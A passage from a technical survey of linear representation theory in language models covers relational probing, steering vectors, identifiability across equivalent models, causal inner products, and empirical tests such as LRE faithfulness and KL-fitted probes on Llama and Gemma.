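The model's replies need not be correct. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) uses the query "What is the tense of the previous sentence?" with the replies "past", "present" and "future". If a poorly trained model labels "I watched a movie" as present tense, a relational probe has to reproduce that mistake. A successful probe therefore shows that the model's answer is a simple function of the embedding, but it does not show whether the embedding contains the true tense. The paper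 also defines a weaker version, in which the probe only has to agree with the model on the most probable reply.

### Steering

A *steering vector* is a vector that one adds to a representation to change the model's behavior. Ideally, it changes one thing and leaves others alone. Marconato and colleagues define this property for a target query q₀ and a list of other queries q₁, …, q_m. The model must linearly represent each query on some subspace, Γ₀ for the target and Γⱼ for each of the others. There must also be a vector v with

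P_Γ₀ A_q₀ v ≠ 0, and P_Γⱼ A_qⱼ v = 0 for every other query.

Replacing f(s) with f(s) + v then changes the right side of the relational equation only for the target query.

The condition on the other queries means that v must be orthogonal to each of their subspaces Γ_qⱼ. Such a v exists exactly when Γ_q₀ is not contained in the span of those subspaces. The published version of Proposition 19 uses their union instead of their span, which makes the condition too weak when there are two or more other queries.

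In the earlier example, the target query asks for the language, so Γ_q₀ is the line along (2, −1). Another query asks whether the text contains a plus sign, and its subspace is the horizontal axis. The vector (0, 1) is orthogonal to that axis. Adding it to f(s) lowers the predicted log-odds of "English" against "Italian" by 1 and does not affect the answer about the plus sign. Adding (−2, 1) instead would lower the log-odds by 5 but also affect the plus-sign answer. If there is also a third query whose subspace is the vertical axis, steering is impossible because only the zero vector is orthogonal to both axes. This is true even though the line along (2, −1) meets each axis only at zero.

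Adding v to f(s) changes the shortcut's prediction of f(sq) and the model's real prediction of the token right after s, but not the network's answer to the query. In a decoder-only transformer, the last layer's output at the end of s affects only the prediction made at that position, so if the query follows, the network computes f(sq) without using f(s). For the token right after s, adding (0, 1) lowers the log-odds of "Rome" against "Roma" by 1, for instance. Marconato and colleagues say that adding the average difference between English and Italian embeddings after "The king sits on the" would change the most probable next word from "throne" to "trono".

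### Paraphrases and queries that ignore the text

The definitions treat a query as a string, so "Is the text written in English?" and "Was the previous text written in English or not?" are different queries, and a model can have different embeddings after them. Marconato and colleagues offer a tentative definition of when one query paraphrases another for a given model. It requires a single nonzero β such that each pair of replies to one query has a matching pair of replies to the other, and the log-odds of the two pairs differ by the factor β after every text. The replies can be different words, so a yes-or-no question about English can have a paraphrase that asks for "A" if the text is in English and "B" if it is not.

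When both queries have two replies, either both such paraphrases are relationally linear or neither is. The log-odds of "yes" against "no" are a fixed multiple of those of "A" against "B", so if one is an affine function of f(s), so is the other. This may not hold for two wordings that mean the same to a person, because a model may not give them proportional log-odds. Valer and colleagues therefore compare such wordings empirically, using prompts that ask whether a sentence is true and take the replies "Yes" and "No" or "True" and "False".

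The definition also accepts pairs that are not paraphrases in the ordinary sense. If a model is consistent, its log-odds of "yes" when asked whether a text is in English equal its log-odds of "no" when asked whether the text is in another language, so these two opposite questions count as paraphrases.

Other queries ignore the text, such as "Whatever follows reply with 42". If the replies have the same probabilities after every text, relational linearity holds trivially, with A_q set to zero and the fixed answer in a_q. Γ_q then contains only the zero vector, so no vector can steer the reply. A query that always produces "42" also counts as a paraphrase of one that always produces "7", since any two nonzero constants are proportional.

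A good score for a relational probe can thus mean that the query had no effect worth explaining. Valer and colleagues propose a check that uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. Their score is

1 − (entropy of the average reply distribution) + (average entropy of the reply distributions).

If the model gives "yes" probability 0.9 after every text, the two entropies are equal and the score is 1, which indicates a trivial case. If it gives "yes" probability 1 after half the texts and "no" probability 1 after the rest, the average distribution splits evenly between the two answers, each individual distribution has zero entropy, and the score is 0.

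### Meaningless strings

None of these definitions requires the words to mean anything. Marconato and colleagues give the example of random strings such as "1fv0sywi" and "eq2op3te". Two pairs of such strings could have parallel unembedding differences, and by Lemma 8 their log-odds would be proportional, as with "easy" and "lucky". A query can also be an arbitrary string of symbols.

A theorem about parallel differences therefore applies equally to grammatical relations and to meaningless ones. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the meaningful cases reflect regularities in human writing, but this is a claim about the data, and the definitions don't include it or depend on it.

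### Definitions that start from concepts

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, begin instead with meaning. They model a concept, such as male versus female, as a hidden variable with two values. The text influences the variable, and the variable influences the next word. They assume that the value can be inferred from the word, so "king" implies male. Each concept then has pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen".

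Two concepts are *causally separable* if one can vary them independently. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because each combination has its own word ("king", "queen", "roi" and "reine"). Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not separable, because one cannot do both to the same word.

Park and colleagues found that the literature uses "linear representation" for three ideas. The *subspace* idea is that the differences between paired words all lie along one line. The *measurement* idea is that a linear probe can predict the probability of a concept's value. The *intervention* idea is that adding a vector changes one concept without changing others.

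They connect the subspace idea to measurement through the unembeddings. A concept such as male to female has an unembedding representation γ_W if the difference for every word pair, such as g("queen") − g("king"), is a positive multiple of γ_W. The multiples must be positive so that the direction always leads from male to female. If the next word is either "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are αf(x)·γ_W, where α is a positive number that depends on the pair of words but not on the text. This result and Lemma 8 both follow from the log-odds formula. Lemma 8 adds the converse and shows that the differences need to be parallel only in N.

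For intervention, they turn to the embeddings. They compare texts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,", which differ in the probability of the target concept but not in the probabilities of other, separable concepts. If the differences between all such embeddings are positive multiples of one vector λ_W, that vector is the concept's embedding representation. Park and colleagues prove that λ_W·γ_W is positive and that λ_W·γ_Z is zero for any separable concept Z with an unembedding representation γ_Z. Adding a multiple of λ_W to an embedding therefore raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without affecting those of "roi" over "king". The zero product has the same role as the orthogonality condition in relational steering. (To relate γ_W to λ_W, they introduce a special inner product.)

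The concept-based approach applies only where suitable pairs exist. Lee and colleagues note that it doesn't extend naturally to features such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature found in Claude 3 Sonnet, since the bridge has no opposite. Nguyen and Leng object in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) that it needs pairs of single tokens and cannot handle ambiguous contrasts. Park, Choe and colleagues later extended it to concepts without a natural contrast, such as whether a word refers to an animal, in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025).

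Marconato and colleagues leave concepts out of their definitions, so they do not need to assume that hidden variables generate language or that a word reveals the values of those variables. The identifiability theorem covers every term in the definitions. The definitions are also easier to test in one respect. Valer and colleagues point out that testing them requires only the model's embeddings and probabilities for a set of texts, with and without the query, and no hand-made list of subjects, relations and correct answers.

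Stating linear properties in terms of outputs has drawbacks, which steering shows most clearly. Causal separability explains why a gender vector should leave the language unchanged. Under the relational definition, the researcher has to list the queries that should stay fixed, and a vector that meets the definition for one list may fail for a longer one. The relational definitions also can't explain why linear properties arise. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) derives linear structure from assumptions about hidden concepts and the distribution of the training data, so a theory that includes neither can't make that argument.

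The two approaches also treat misleading correlations differently. Park and colleagues give the example of a collection in which French texts are disproportionately about men. A probe trained on it to detect gender might rely partly on the language of the text, whereas the direction from "king" to "queen" would not include language. If the model itself doesn't use language to infer gender, the relational definition in principle rules out a probe that does, because the probe must match the model's replies after every text, including French texts about women. A probe fitted to a sample of texts can still pick up the correlation, so a researcher who wants to test the relational property has to choose texts in which the correlation is absent.

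## Checking whether all equivalent models share the property

If a linear property can be written as an equation between next-token probabilities, either all equivalent models have it or none do. Relational linearity can be written this way under two conditions, and parallelism between vectors can be written this way only inside the identified subspace N. Properties of angles and lengths generally can't be written as such an equation.

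### Relational linearity

Theorem 14 of *All or None* concerns two distribution-equivalent models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), whose vectors may have different lengths. Suppose the first model linearly represents a query q on a subspace Γ, and suppose that

- Γ lies in N, the part of the unembedding space that affects the outputs, and
- Γ_q, which contains the directions of f(s) that matter for the query, lies in M, the corresponding part of the embedding space.

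Then the second model linearly represents q on a subspace Γ′ of its N′. Γ′ contains the vectors of N′ that the matrix B from the previous theorem maps into Γ. If Γ contains the difference between "yes" and "no" in the first model, Γ′ contains the part of that difference in the second model that affects the second model's outputs. In that case, both models have the property for the same replies.

Marconato and colleagues prove this by substituting the matrices A and B into the definition. A shorter route goes through the log-odds. Write ℓ_y(s) for the log-odds of token y against the reference token y₀ after the text s, and take any vector γ in Γ. Relational linearity gives

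γ·f(sq) = (A_qᵀγ)·f(s) + γ·a_q.

Since γ lies in N, and N lies in the span of the unembedding differences, γ is a weighted sum of vectors g₀(y) with some weights c_y. The left side is therefore the same weighted sum of log-odds after sq. On the right, A_qᵀγ belongs to Γ_q and so to M. Its dot product with f(s) depends only on P_M f(s), which is a linear function of the log-odds after s. With suitable weights e_y, and k for the constant γ·a_q, the equation becomes

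Σ c_y ℓ_y(sq) = k + Σ e_y ℓ_y(s) for every text s.

This equation contains only probabilities and fixed numbers, so it also holds for the second model. There, each log-odds is a dot product of f′ and g₀′(y), which gives

f′(sq)·(Σ c_y g₀′(y)) = k + f′(s)·(Σ e_y g₀′(y)).

The left side is one coordinate of the embedding after the query, and the right side is an affine function of the embedding before the query. We can project the sum on the left onto N′ and the sum on the right onto M′, because the removed parts don't change the dot products. Repeating the argument for each vector in a basis of Γ gives Γ′, the matrix and the constant vector for the second model.

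The projections also show that the second model meets both conditions. Γ′ lies in N′, and the directions that matter for the query lie in M′. The same argument therefore works with the two models swapped. If one equivalent model lacks the property in this form, they all do, which is what "all or none" means in the paper's title.

A model that satisfies the diversity condition meets both conditions, since M and N are then the whole space. Any relational linearity found in a diverse model therefore appears in every equivalent model, including those with longer vectors.

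In other models, the condition on Γ is easy to satisfy. The embeddings have a dot product of zero with any vector in Γ that is orthogonal to N. Marconato and colleagues remark that relational linearity is therefore trivial when Γ does not lie in N, but a vector that is partly in N still gives a nontrivial condition. We can replace such a vector with its projection onto N without changing its dot product with any embedding.

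Only the condition on Γ_q can fail. Failure with one choice of A_q is not conclusive, because A_q may not be unique. For example, if some coordinate of f(s) is zero for every text, the corresponding column of A_q can hold any numbers, and some choices put Γ_q outside M when a column of zeros might keep it inside.

Relational probing carries over to equivalent models along with relational linearity, because relational linearity implies it. Steering also carries over if the target query and all the others meet the conditions, because an invertible map between M and M′ preserves the requirement for a steering vector to exist. Linear subspaces are slightly more complicated, because the definition covers only subspaces of G, the span of the unembedding differences, and M may not lie in G when the order of the two projections matters.

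### An example with three tokens

Suppose a model has two-dimensional embeddings and the tokens "no", "yes" and "other". With "no" as the reference, g₀("yes") = (1, 0) and g₀("other") = (0, 1), so the two coordinates of an embedding (a, b) are the log-odds of "yes" and "other" against "no". Three texts have the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Appending the query q to any text with embedding (a, b) changes the embedding to (2b − 1, 0).

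We are interested in "yes" against "no", so Γ is the horizontal axis. The matrix A_q has rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), and a_q is (−1, 0). Γ_q is the vertical axis, because only b affects the reply. In terms of outputs, the property is

ℓ_yes(sq) = 2ℓ_other(s) − 1.

We now apply the matrix swap from the first section, f′(x) = A⁻¹f(x) and g′(y) = Aᵀg(y), where A has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). An embedding (a, b) becomes (a − b, b). The unembedding differences become (1, 1) for "yes" and (0, 1) for "other".

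| Text | f(s) | f(sq) | f′(s) | f′(sq) | Log-odds of "yes" against "no" after sq |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| s₂ | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| s₃ | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |

The last column is the same in both models, computed as f(sq)·(1, 0) in the first and f′(sq)·(1, 1) in the second. The shortcut also works in the second model. The general formula for its new matrix is A⁻¹A_qA, which here equals A_q, so the second model also computes the embedding after the query as (2y − 1, 0), where y is the second coordinate of the embedding before the query. For s₂, this correctly sends (−1, 1) to (1, 0).

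The second model's geometry is quite different from the first's. The angle between the differences for "yes" and "other" has fallen from 90 to 45 degrees, and the angle between the embeddings of s₁ and s₂ has grown from 90 to 135 degrees. The embedding of s₃, which was equally far from those of s₁ and s₂ in the first model, is now closer to that of s₂.

Steering works in both models, but with vectors of different lengths. Adding (0, 1) to f(s) raises the predicted log-odds of "yes" after the query by 2. The equivalent vector in the second model is A⁻¹(0, 1) = (−1, 1), which is about 1.4 times as long. Comparing two models by the effect of a length-1 steering vector would therefore be misleading, even if the models had identical outputs.

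### A property that depends on an invisible coordinate

We can make the condition on Γ_q fail by adding a fourth text s₄, with embedding (0, 0), and another query r. After r, the log-odds of "yes" against "no" are 2(a − b)² − 1, and those of "other" against "no" are zero. For these four texts, the model in effect answers whether exactly one of a and b is 1.

Appending (a − b)² to every embedding and a zero to every unembedding gives a larger model with the same outputs.

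| Text | Embedding in the smaller model | Embedding in the larger model | Log-odds of "yes" against "no" after r |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| s₂ | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | 1 |
| s₃ | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | −1 |
| s₄ | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | −1 |

In the larger model, the log-odds after r are twice the third coordinate minus 1, so the model linearly represents r for the replies "yes" and "no". In the smaller model, the two texts that lead to "yes" lie at opposite corners of a square, and the two that lead to "no" lie at the other two corners. No straight line separates the two pairs, so a linear probe cannot even predict which reply is more probable for all four texts.

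The theorem doesn't apply to r because Γ_r is the third axis, while M is the plane of the first two coordinates. It does apply to q, which uses only the second coordinate. A model can therefore have two relational properties that look equally linear, even though equivalent models need to share only one of them.

Marconato and colleagues make the same point in general terms. They take an embedding whose part outside M matters for the query and set that part equal to the square of the corresponding part in an equivalent model. The embedding after the query then depends nonlinearly on the equivalent model's embedding before the query.

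From any model, we can build a smallest model with the same outputs by keeping only the part of each embedding in M, writing that part in as many coordinates as M has dimensions, and projecting the unembedding differences onto M as well. This model satisfies the diversity condition. By Theorem 14, a relational property holds in every equivalent model exactly when it holds in the smallest one, so we only need to check that one. In the example, the smallest model is the one with two coordinates, where q holds and r does not.

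### Parallel differences

By Theorem 15, two vectors in the span of the unembedding differences are parallel within N if and only if their counterparts in a distribution-equivalent model are parallel within N′. For differences between tokens, this follows from Lemma 8, since being parallel in N means that two log-odds are proportional after every text. More generally, the matrix B relates N′ to N, and an invertible matrix sends parallel vectors to parallel vectors.

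The factor β is also the same in every equivalent model. If the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" is twice the step from "easy" to "easiest" within N, it is twice as long in all of them, although the length of each step can differ between models.

Differences that are parallel within N may not be parallel in the full space. In the previous section's three-dimensional example with "easy" and "lucky", the two differences were parallel only within N. Setting the third coordinate of every unembedding to zero gives a second model with the same outputs, in which the differences are parallel in the full space. A researcher would see perfect parallelism in the second model but might see none in the first.

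When a model is diverse, any equivalent model with the same number of coordinates is diverse as well, and parallelism in the full space holds in both or neither. This does not extend to longer vectors. A larger equivalent model can give its unembeddings arbitrary values in an extra coordinate where all its embeddings are zero, and this breaks parallelism everywhere except within N′. (The theory thus leaves room for models whose parallel structure is hard to see, yet, as Marconato and colleagues observe, it often shows up in principal-component plots.)

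The same reasoning applies to steps between the embeddings of texts, with M and A in place of N and B.

### Sorting common findings

For many reported findings, we can now work out whether an equivalent model must share them. The last column of the table covers models with the same number of coordinates, at least one of which is diverse, so a single invertible matrix relates them.

| Finding in one model | Must every equivalent model have it? | Must diverse models with the same d have it? |
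|---|---|---|
| Relational linearity | Yes, if Γ lies in N and Γ_q in M | Yes |
| A linear boundary separates two groups of texts | Yes, if the probe's weight vector lies in M | Yes |
| Two unembedding differences are parallel | Only within N | Yes |
| The embeddings of certain texts lie on an ellipse | Only for their parts in M | Yes |
| Two unembedding differences are orthogonal, or have a given cosine similarity | No | No |
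| A vector has a given norm, or two vectors a given distance | No | No |
| A direction is a leading principal component | No | No |

"No" means that the outputs do not guarantee the finding. Two particular models may still agree on it.

The entry for linear separation holds in only one direction. If a probe with weights in M separates English from non-English texts, every equivalent model has such a probe. But an equivalent model may have a probe that separates them using an extra coordinate even when no probe with weights in M does, as the parity example in the first section showed. The labels may come from people and don't have to be related to the model's replies.

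The existence of a good probe is also a safer finding than the particular probe that training returns. Many training procedures penalize large weights, and replacing a model with an equivalent one changes which weights are large. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* notes that the usual penalty on squared weights gives consistent results only under changes that preserve distances. With this penalty, the same procedure can find probes of different accuracy in two equally separable models.

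Principal components are the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, so they depend on the scale of each coordinate. Suppose the embeddings have variance 4 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical axis, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. The first principal component is horizontal. If we divide the first coordinate of every embedding by 10 and multiply the first coordinate of every unembedding by 10, the outputs stay the same, but the horizontal variance falls to 0.04 and the first component becomes vertical.

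*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* sorts a longer list of quantities by which transformations preserve them. Any invertible matrix preserves the dimension of a subspace and the dimension of the intersection of two subspaces. Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve angles, orthogonality and leading principal subspaces. Rotations and reflections also preserve norms and distances, but scaling does not. Shifting the whole space preserves distances but can change the norms of individual vectors. This classification is useful when we know more about a model than we can learn from its outputs. If one could show that training always produced the same model up to a rotation and a change of scale, angles would be comparable across training runs but norms would not.

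One objection is that angles are still facts about the particular trained network. According to the paper, this is true, but a researcher who wants to attribute the angles to anything more general has to show that they are stable across random seeds and training runs. The theorems on identical outputs can't replace that test.

For a direction v in the embedding space and a direction w in the unembedding space, the dot product v·w is the same in both models for the same reason that the scores are, so a steering vector has the same effect on a probe in both. The cosine similarity of v and w is not preserved, because it divides the dot product by their lengths, which can differ between the models. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* points out that researchers routinely compute this cosine anyway, since computers store both vectors as lists of d numbers. The paper proves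 that, in two or more dimensions, the only rule that turns probe weights into steering vectors consistently under every invertible matrix is the one that sends everything to zero, so a useful conversion requires first choosing a notion of length and angle.

### Circles and ellipses

Features that do not lie along a single direction can also have shared geometry. Engels and colleagues found circular representations of days and months in language models. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* uses them as an example of a two-dimensional structure that takes part in a model's computation and that no single direction can replace. Marconato and colleagues mention circular representations as a nonlinear property and leave open whether equivalent models must share them.

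In the diverse case, the last-layer embeddings of equivalent models are related by an invertible matrix, which turns a circle into an ellipse and an ellipse into another ellipse. For example, the four points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) lie on a circle of radius 1. In the second model of the three-token example they become (1, 0), (−1, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, −1), which lie on the ellipse (x + y)² + y² = 1 but not on a circle around the origin. So diverse equivalent models share the property that the days of the week lie on an ellipse, but not the property that they lie on a circle.

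The weaker claim that the points lie on an ellipse is still informative, although less so for small sets. An ellipse has five adjustable numbers, so it can often pass exactly through five points in a plane. Seven days on an ellipse satisfy two further conditions, and twelve months satisfy seven. Equivalent models also share the order of the points around the ellipse, though its direction may be reversed.

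If one matrix R turns the embedding for each day into the embedding for the next, the corresponding matrix in the other model is A⁻¹RA. Applying it seven times still returns each embedding to its starting point. A plot of the embeddings can look different, though, because a matrix that strongly squeezes one direction can make the ellipse so narrow that the days seem to lie on a line.

Without diversity, all of this applies only to the parts of the embeddings in M. If a circle depends on a coordinate that doesn't affect the outputs, an equivalent model can flatten or scramble it.

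### The causal inner product

Much work on linear representations uses angles, especially to argue that a model stores unrelated concepts in orthogonal directions. The matrix swap makes such claims arbitrary unless there is a reason to prefer one set of coordinates. Park and colleagues, whose definitions start from concepts, proposed a different way to measure angles in response.

An inner product assigns a number to each pair of vectors and so defines lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is one example. Others have the form uᵀKv, where K is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. A *causal inner product* is one under which causally separable concepts, such as gender and language, have orthogonal unembedding representations.

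In practice, Park and colleagues use K = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings over the vocabulary. They motivate this choice by assuming that separable concepts vary independently across words. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains that multiplying every unembedding by Σ^(−1/2), called whitening, and then taking ordinary dot products gives the same angles. The paper uses this measure to study how concepts are related inside a model, interpreting values near zero as approximate separability and larger values as a remaining association.

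Does this remove the arbitrariness? Between diverse models with the same d, it does. When each unembedding difference u becomes Aᵀu, the covariance matrix becomes AᵀΣA, and

(Aᵀu)ᵀ(AᵀΣA)⁻¹(Aᵀv) = uᵀΣ⁻¹v.

The matrix A cancels. In the three-token example, the ordinary angle between the differences for "yes" and "other" is 90 degrees in one model and 45 in the other, but with the covariance-based inner product it is 60 degrees in both. In models that aren't diverse, Σ may not be invertible, or it may include variation outside N that doesn't affect the outputs, so one would first have to restrict the calculation to N.

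However, an angle that all equivalent models share is not necessarily meaningful. The 60 degrees in the example depend on giving each token equal weight in the covariance. If "no" has weight one half and the other tokens one quarter each, perhaps because "no" is more common, the angle is about 70.5 degrees, again in both models. Requiring agreement between equivalent models therefore rules out the ordinary dot product but leaves many other inner products. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) presents the causal inner product as a particular choice of matrix and shift, and notes that every such choice gives the same output distribution, so the outputs alone give no reason to prefer one.

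Whitening can also produce orthogonality by itself. Suppose there are four tokens in three dimensions, and their unembeddings do not lie in a plane. With equal weights, whitening always turns them into the corners of a regular tetrahedron, whose opposite edges are perpendicular. The difference between any two tokens is then orthogonal to the difference between the other two, regardless of what the tokens mean or how the model was trained. The effect is less extreme in a real vocabulary, which has far more tokens than coordinates, but it is still hard to treat orthogonality after whitening as proof that the model has learned to separate two concepts. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* reports that Golechha and colleagues raised this objection, arguing that nearly orthogonal directions are common in high-dimensional spaces anyway and that whitening can create them.

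The causal inner product is more informative when used to connect the embedding and unembedding spaces. Under Park and colleagues' theory, multiplying a concept's unembedding representation γ_W by Σ⁻¹ gives λ_W, the direction to move the embedding to change that concept. This predicted direction transforms like an embedding, so its effect on every log-odds is the same in all diverse equivalents with the same d. One can test the prediction by adding λ_W to f(x) and checking whether only the odds for the target concept change. The prediction could fail this test, whereas two whitened differences may be orthogonal for reasons unrelated to the concepts.

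## Testing for linear relations in a real model

Testing a real network for relational linearity requires finding the affine map that replaces the query. Researchers first computed this map from the network's derivatives and later fitted it to the network's outputs.

### A map from the network's derivatives

In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) used derivatives to construct a map they called a *linear relational embedding* (LRE), after Paccanaro and Hinton's method.

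For the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", the map starts from s, the hidden state at the last token of "Miles Davis" after an early or middle layer. It should produce o, the last-layer hidden state from which the network predicts "trumpet". The network computes o = F(s), where F is a complicated nonlinear function. The procedure replaces F with an affine map:

1. Pick eight subjects with known answers. For each one, write a prompt that gives the other seven facts as examples before it.
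2. For each subject sᵢ, compute F(sᵢ) and the Jacobian Jᵢ, the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in s changes o. Near sᵢ, F(s) is approximately F(sᵢ) + Jᵢ(s − sᵢ).
3. Average over the eight subjects. The average of Jᵢ is a matrix W, and the average of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ is a vector b.
4. Multiply W by a constant β, which gives LRE(s) = βWs + b.

*Faithfulness* is the share of new subjects for which the highest-scoring token stays the same when LRE(s) replaces o.

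The constant β is a correction found by trial and error. When Hernandez and colleagues compared pairs of subjects in four relations, o changed about 2.5 to 4.3 times as much as W predicted. In GPT-J, they set β to 2.25 for every relation, which raised average faithfulness from 0.43 to 0.59. With β = 0, the map returns the same vector for every subject and still matches the network's output 17% of the time, so a faithfulness of 0.2 is only slightly better than ignoring the subject.

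The test covered 47 relations with more than 10,000 facts, and used only the facts that the model got right. Faithfulness in GPT-J exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations. It was highest for grammatical relations, at 98% for comparatives such as "easy" to "easier" and 95% for past tenses.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, repeated the test on a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, for the 28 relations whose subjects are named entities. The two models differ on many relations but fail on the same ones:

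| Relation | Faithfulness in GPT-J | Faithfulness in OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Country to largest city | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Country to capital | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Athlete to sport | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Person to university | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Musician to instrument | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Country to currency | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Company to headquarters | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Person to mother | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Person to father | 0.07 | 0.07 |
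| Company to chief executive | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The higher values for OLMo don't show that it is more linear. Rohweder and colleagues chose from 36 combinations of layer and β separately for each relation, and scored the map on the same subjects they had used to make that choice. Hernandez and colleagues used one β throughout and chose layers by a different criterion.

GPT-J correctly names the chief executives of 69 companies, so lack of knowledge does not explain the failures. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that the model computes these answers nonlinearly. The relations that fail most clearly have names of people or companies as answers, and they suggest that there may be too many possible answers for a single layer to encode linearly. Such pairs may also be rare in the training text, as Lee and colleagues note for companies and their chief executives. However, a low score rules out only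 one affine map, built from derivatives at eight points, and another might do better.

Hernandez and colleagues also tested whether the map describes something the network uses. They inverted a simplified version of W to find a change to s that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar", made the change inside the network, and checked whether "guitar" became the most probable next token. These edits succeeded 81% of the time on average, and for almost all relations more often than the map correctly predicted the network's answers. An edit only has to push the state far enough in a suitable direction, so its success is weaker evidence of linearity than an accurate prediction for every subject.

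### How faithfulness can mislead

Faithfulness depends only on the first token of the answer. OLMo's first token is "University" for 54 of the 91 people in the university relation, so a map can match it for those people without distinguishing one university from another. Rohweder and colleagues got a perfect faithfulness of 1.000 for the birth years and election years of presidents, but OLMo's tokenizer makes the space before a year a separate token, so the network and the map had both predicted only a space. With the space moved into the prompt, faithfulness fell to 0.74 for birth years and 0.79 for election years.

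Even a correctly measured score may reflect the subjects more than the relation. Rohweder and colleagues computed a similar map from the prompt "{} is known for", with names of countries, people and so on in the gap. This map used no information about the 28 relations, but they checked how highly it ranked the model's answers to each one. The ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74 in OLMo and at 0.43 to 0.69 in six other models. They conclude that a relation tends to be linear when the model readily associates its answer with the subject. The main exceptions are relations with very few possible answers, where the map can succeed by elimination, and relations with hundreds, where it nearly always fails.

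A further experiment combined the matrix for "largest city" with the constant vector for "capital". For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, this combination gave the correct capital in 12 cases, as many as the capital relation's own map. The constant vector alone gave none. The reverse combination was somewhat less successful, giving 8 largest cities against 12. It seems that related queries can share much of their matrix A_q and that the constant a_q determines which kind of answer they produce.

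### Related tests in 2026

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) used the averaged Jacobian to study hierarchies, such as Osaka being in Japan and Japan being in Eastern Asia. They inverted the map to get a direction for each parent, such as "part of Japan", and assigned each child to the parent whose direction had the largest dot product with the child's hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B, this gave the correct parent for 52% of research topics, 68% of locations and 93% of organizations. They had first removed the facts that the model got wrong in a multiple-choice test. For locations, they built the maps from Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa, so the test places did not closely resemble the training examples.

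Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to recognize which of five relations a text expresses, given five examples of each. Their best probes, which used the separate contributions of the network's attention heads, were correct about 91% of the time. The probes take their input just before the model writes the object, after it has processed the surrounding text. These results show that a linear probe can identify the type of relation, but not that a linear map leads from the subject to the object.

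### Fitting a probe to the model's answers

The definition of relational probing requires a match between whole probability distributions, while faithfulness only compares the most probable tokens. Valer and colleagues test the stronger property by fitting a probe directly:

1. Collect a set of texts, and choose a query and its possible replies, such as "past", "present" and "future".
2. Run the model on each text together with the query. Record the probabilities of the replies, rescaled to sum to one, as pᵢ(y).
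3. Run the model on the text alone and record the hidden state hᵢ at some layer.
4. Train a linear softmax on the hidden states. It gives each reply a probability p̂ᵢ(y) proportional to exp(w_y·hᵢ + b_y), and training adjusts the weights w_y and the numbers b_y to bring p̂ᵢ close to pᵢ.
5. Measure the result on a fifth of the texts, which training did not use.

The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over the N texts:

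KL = (1/N) Σᵢ Σ_y pᵢ(y) log [ pᵢ(y) / p̂ᵢ(y) ].

It is zero when the probe reproduces every distribution exactly, and positive otherwise. (The published formula has the fraction upside down, which would make the value negative.) Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1. If the probe gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, the divergence is 0.04, using natural logarithms. It rises to 0.37 if the probe gives "yes" 0.5, and to 1.76 if the probe gives it 0.1.

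As a baseline, Valer and colleagues train the same kind of probe after shuffling the hidden states, which pairs each text's answers with another text's hidden state. This probe can learn which replies are common but nothing about individual texts.

The method is faster than the LRE because it avoids Jacobians. Fitting probes at all layers took about 40 minutes per query, whereas the LRE took about 30 minutes for a single layer.

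### Results for Llama and Gemma

Valer and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, with 4,096 coordinates, and Gemma-2-2B, with 2,304. They used four sets of 8,000 to 10,000 sentences and asked for the language (out of 20), the tense, whether the sentence is a fact or an opinion, and whether it is true. The results below are for each model's middle layer. The last column compares the probe's top reply with the model's using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and wrongly assigned replies.

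| Model and query | Collapse score | KL of the average answer | KL with shuffled states | KL of the probe | F1 of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, language | 0.46 | 1.62 | 2.04 | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| Llama, tense | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Llama, subjectivity | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| Llama, truthfulness | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| Gemma, language | 0.22 | 2.34 | 6.16 | 2.19 | 0.62 |
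| Gemma, tense | 0.05 | 1.04 | 1.70 | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| Gemma, subjectivity | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Gemma, truthfulness | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.90 |

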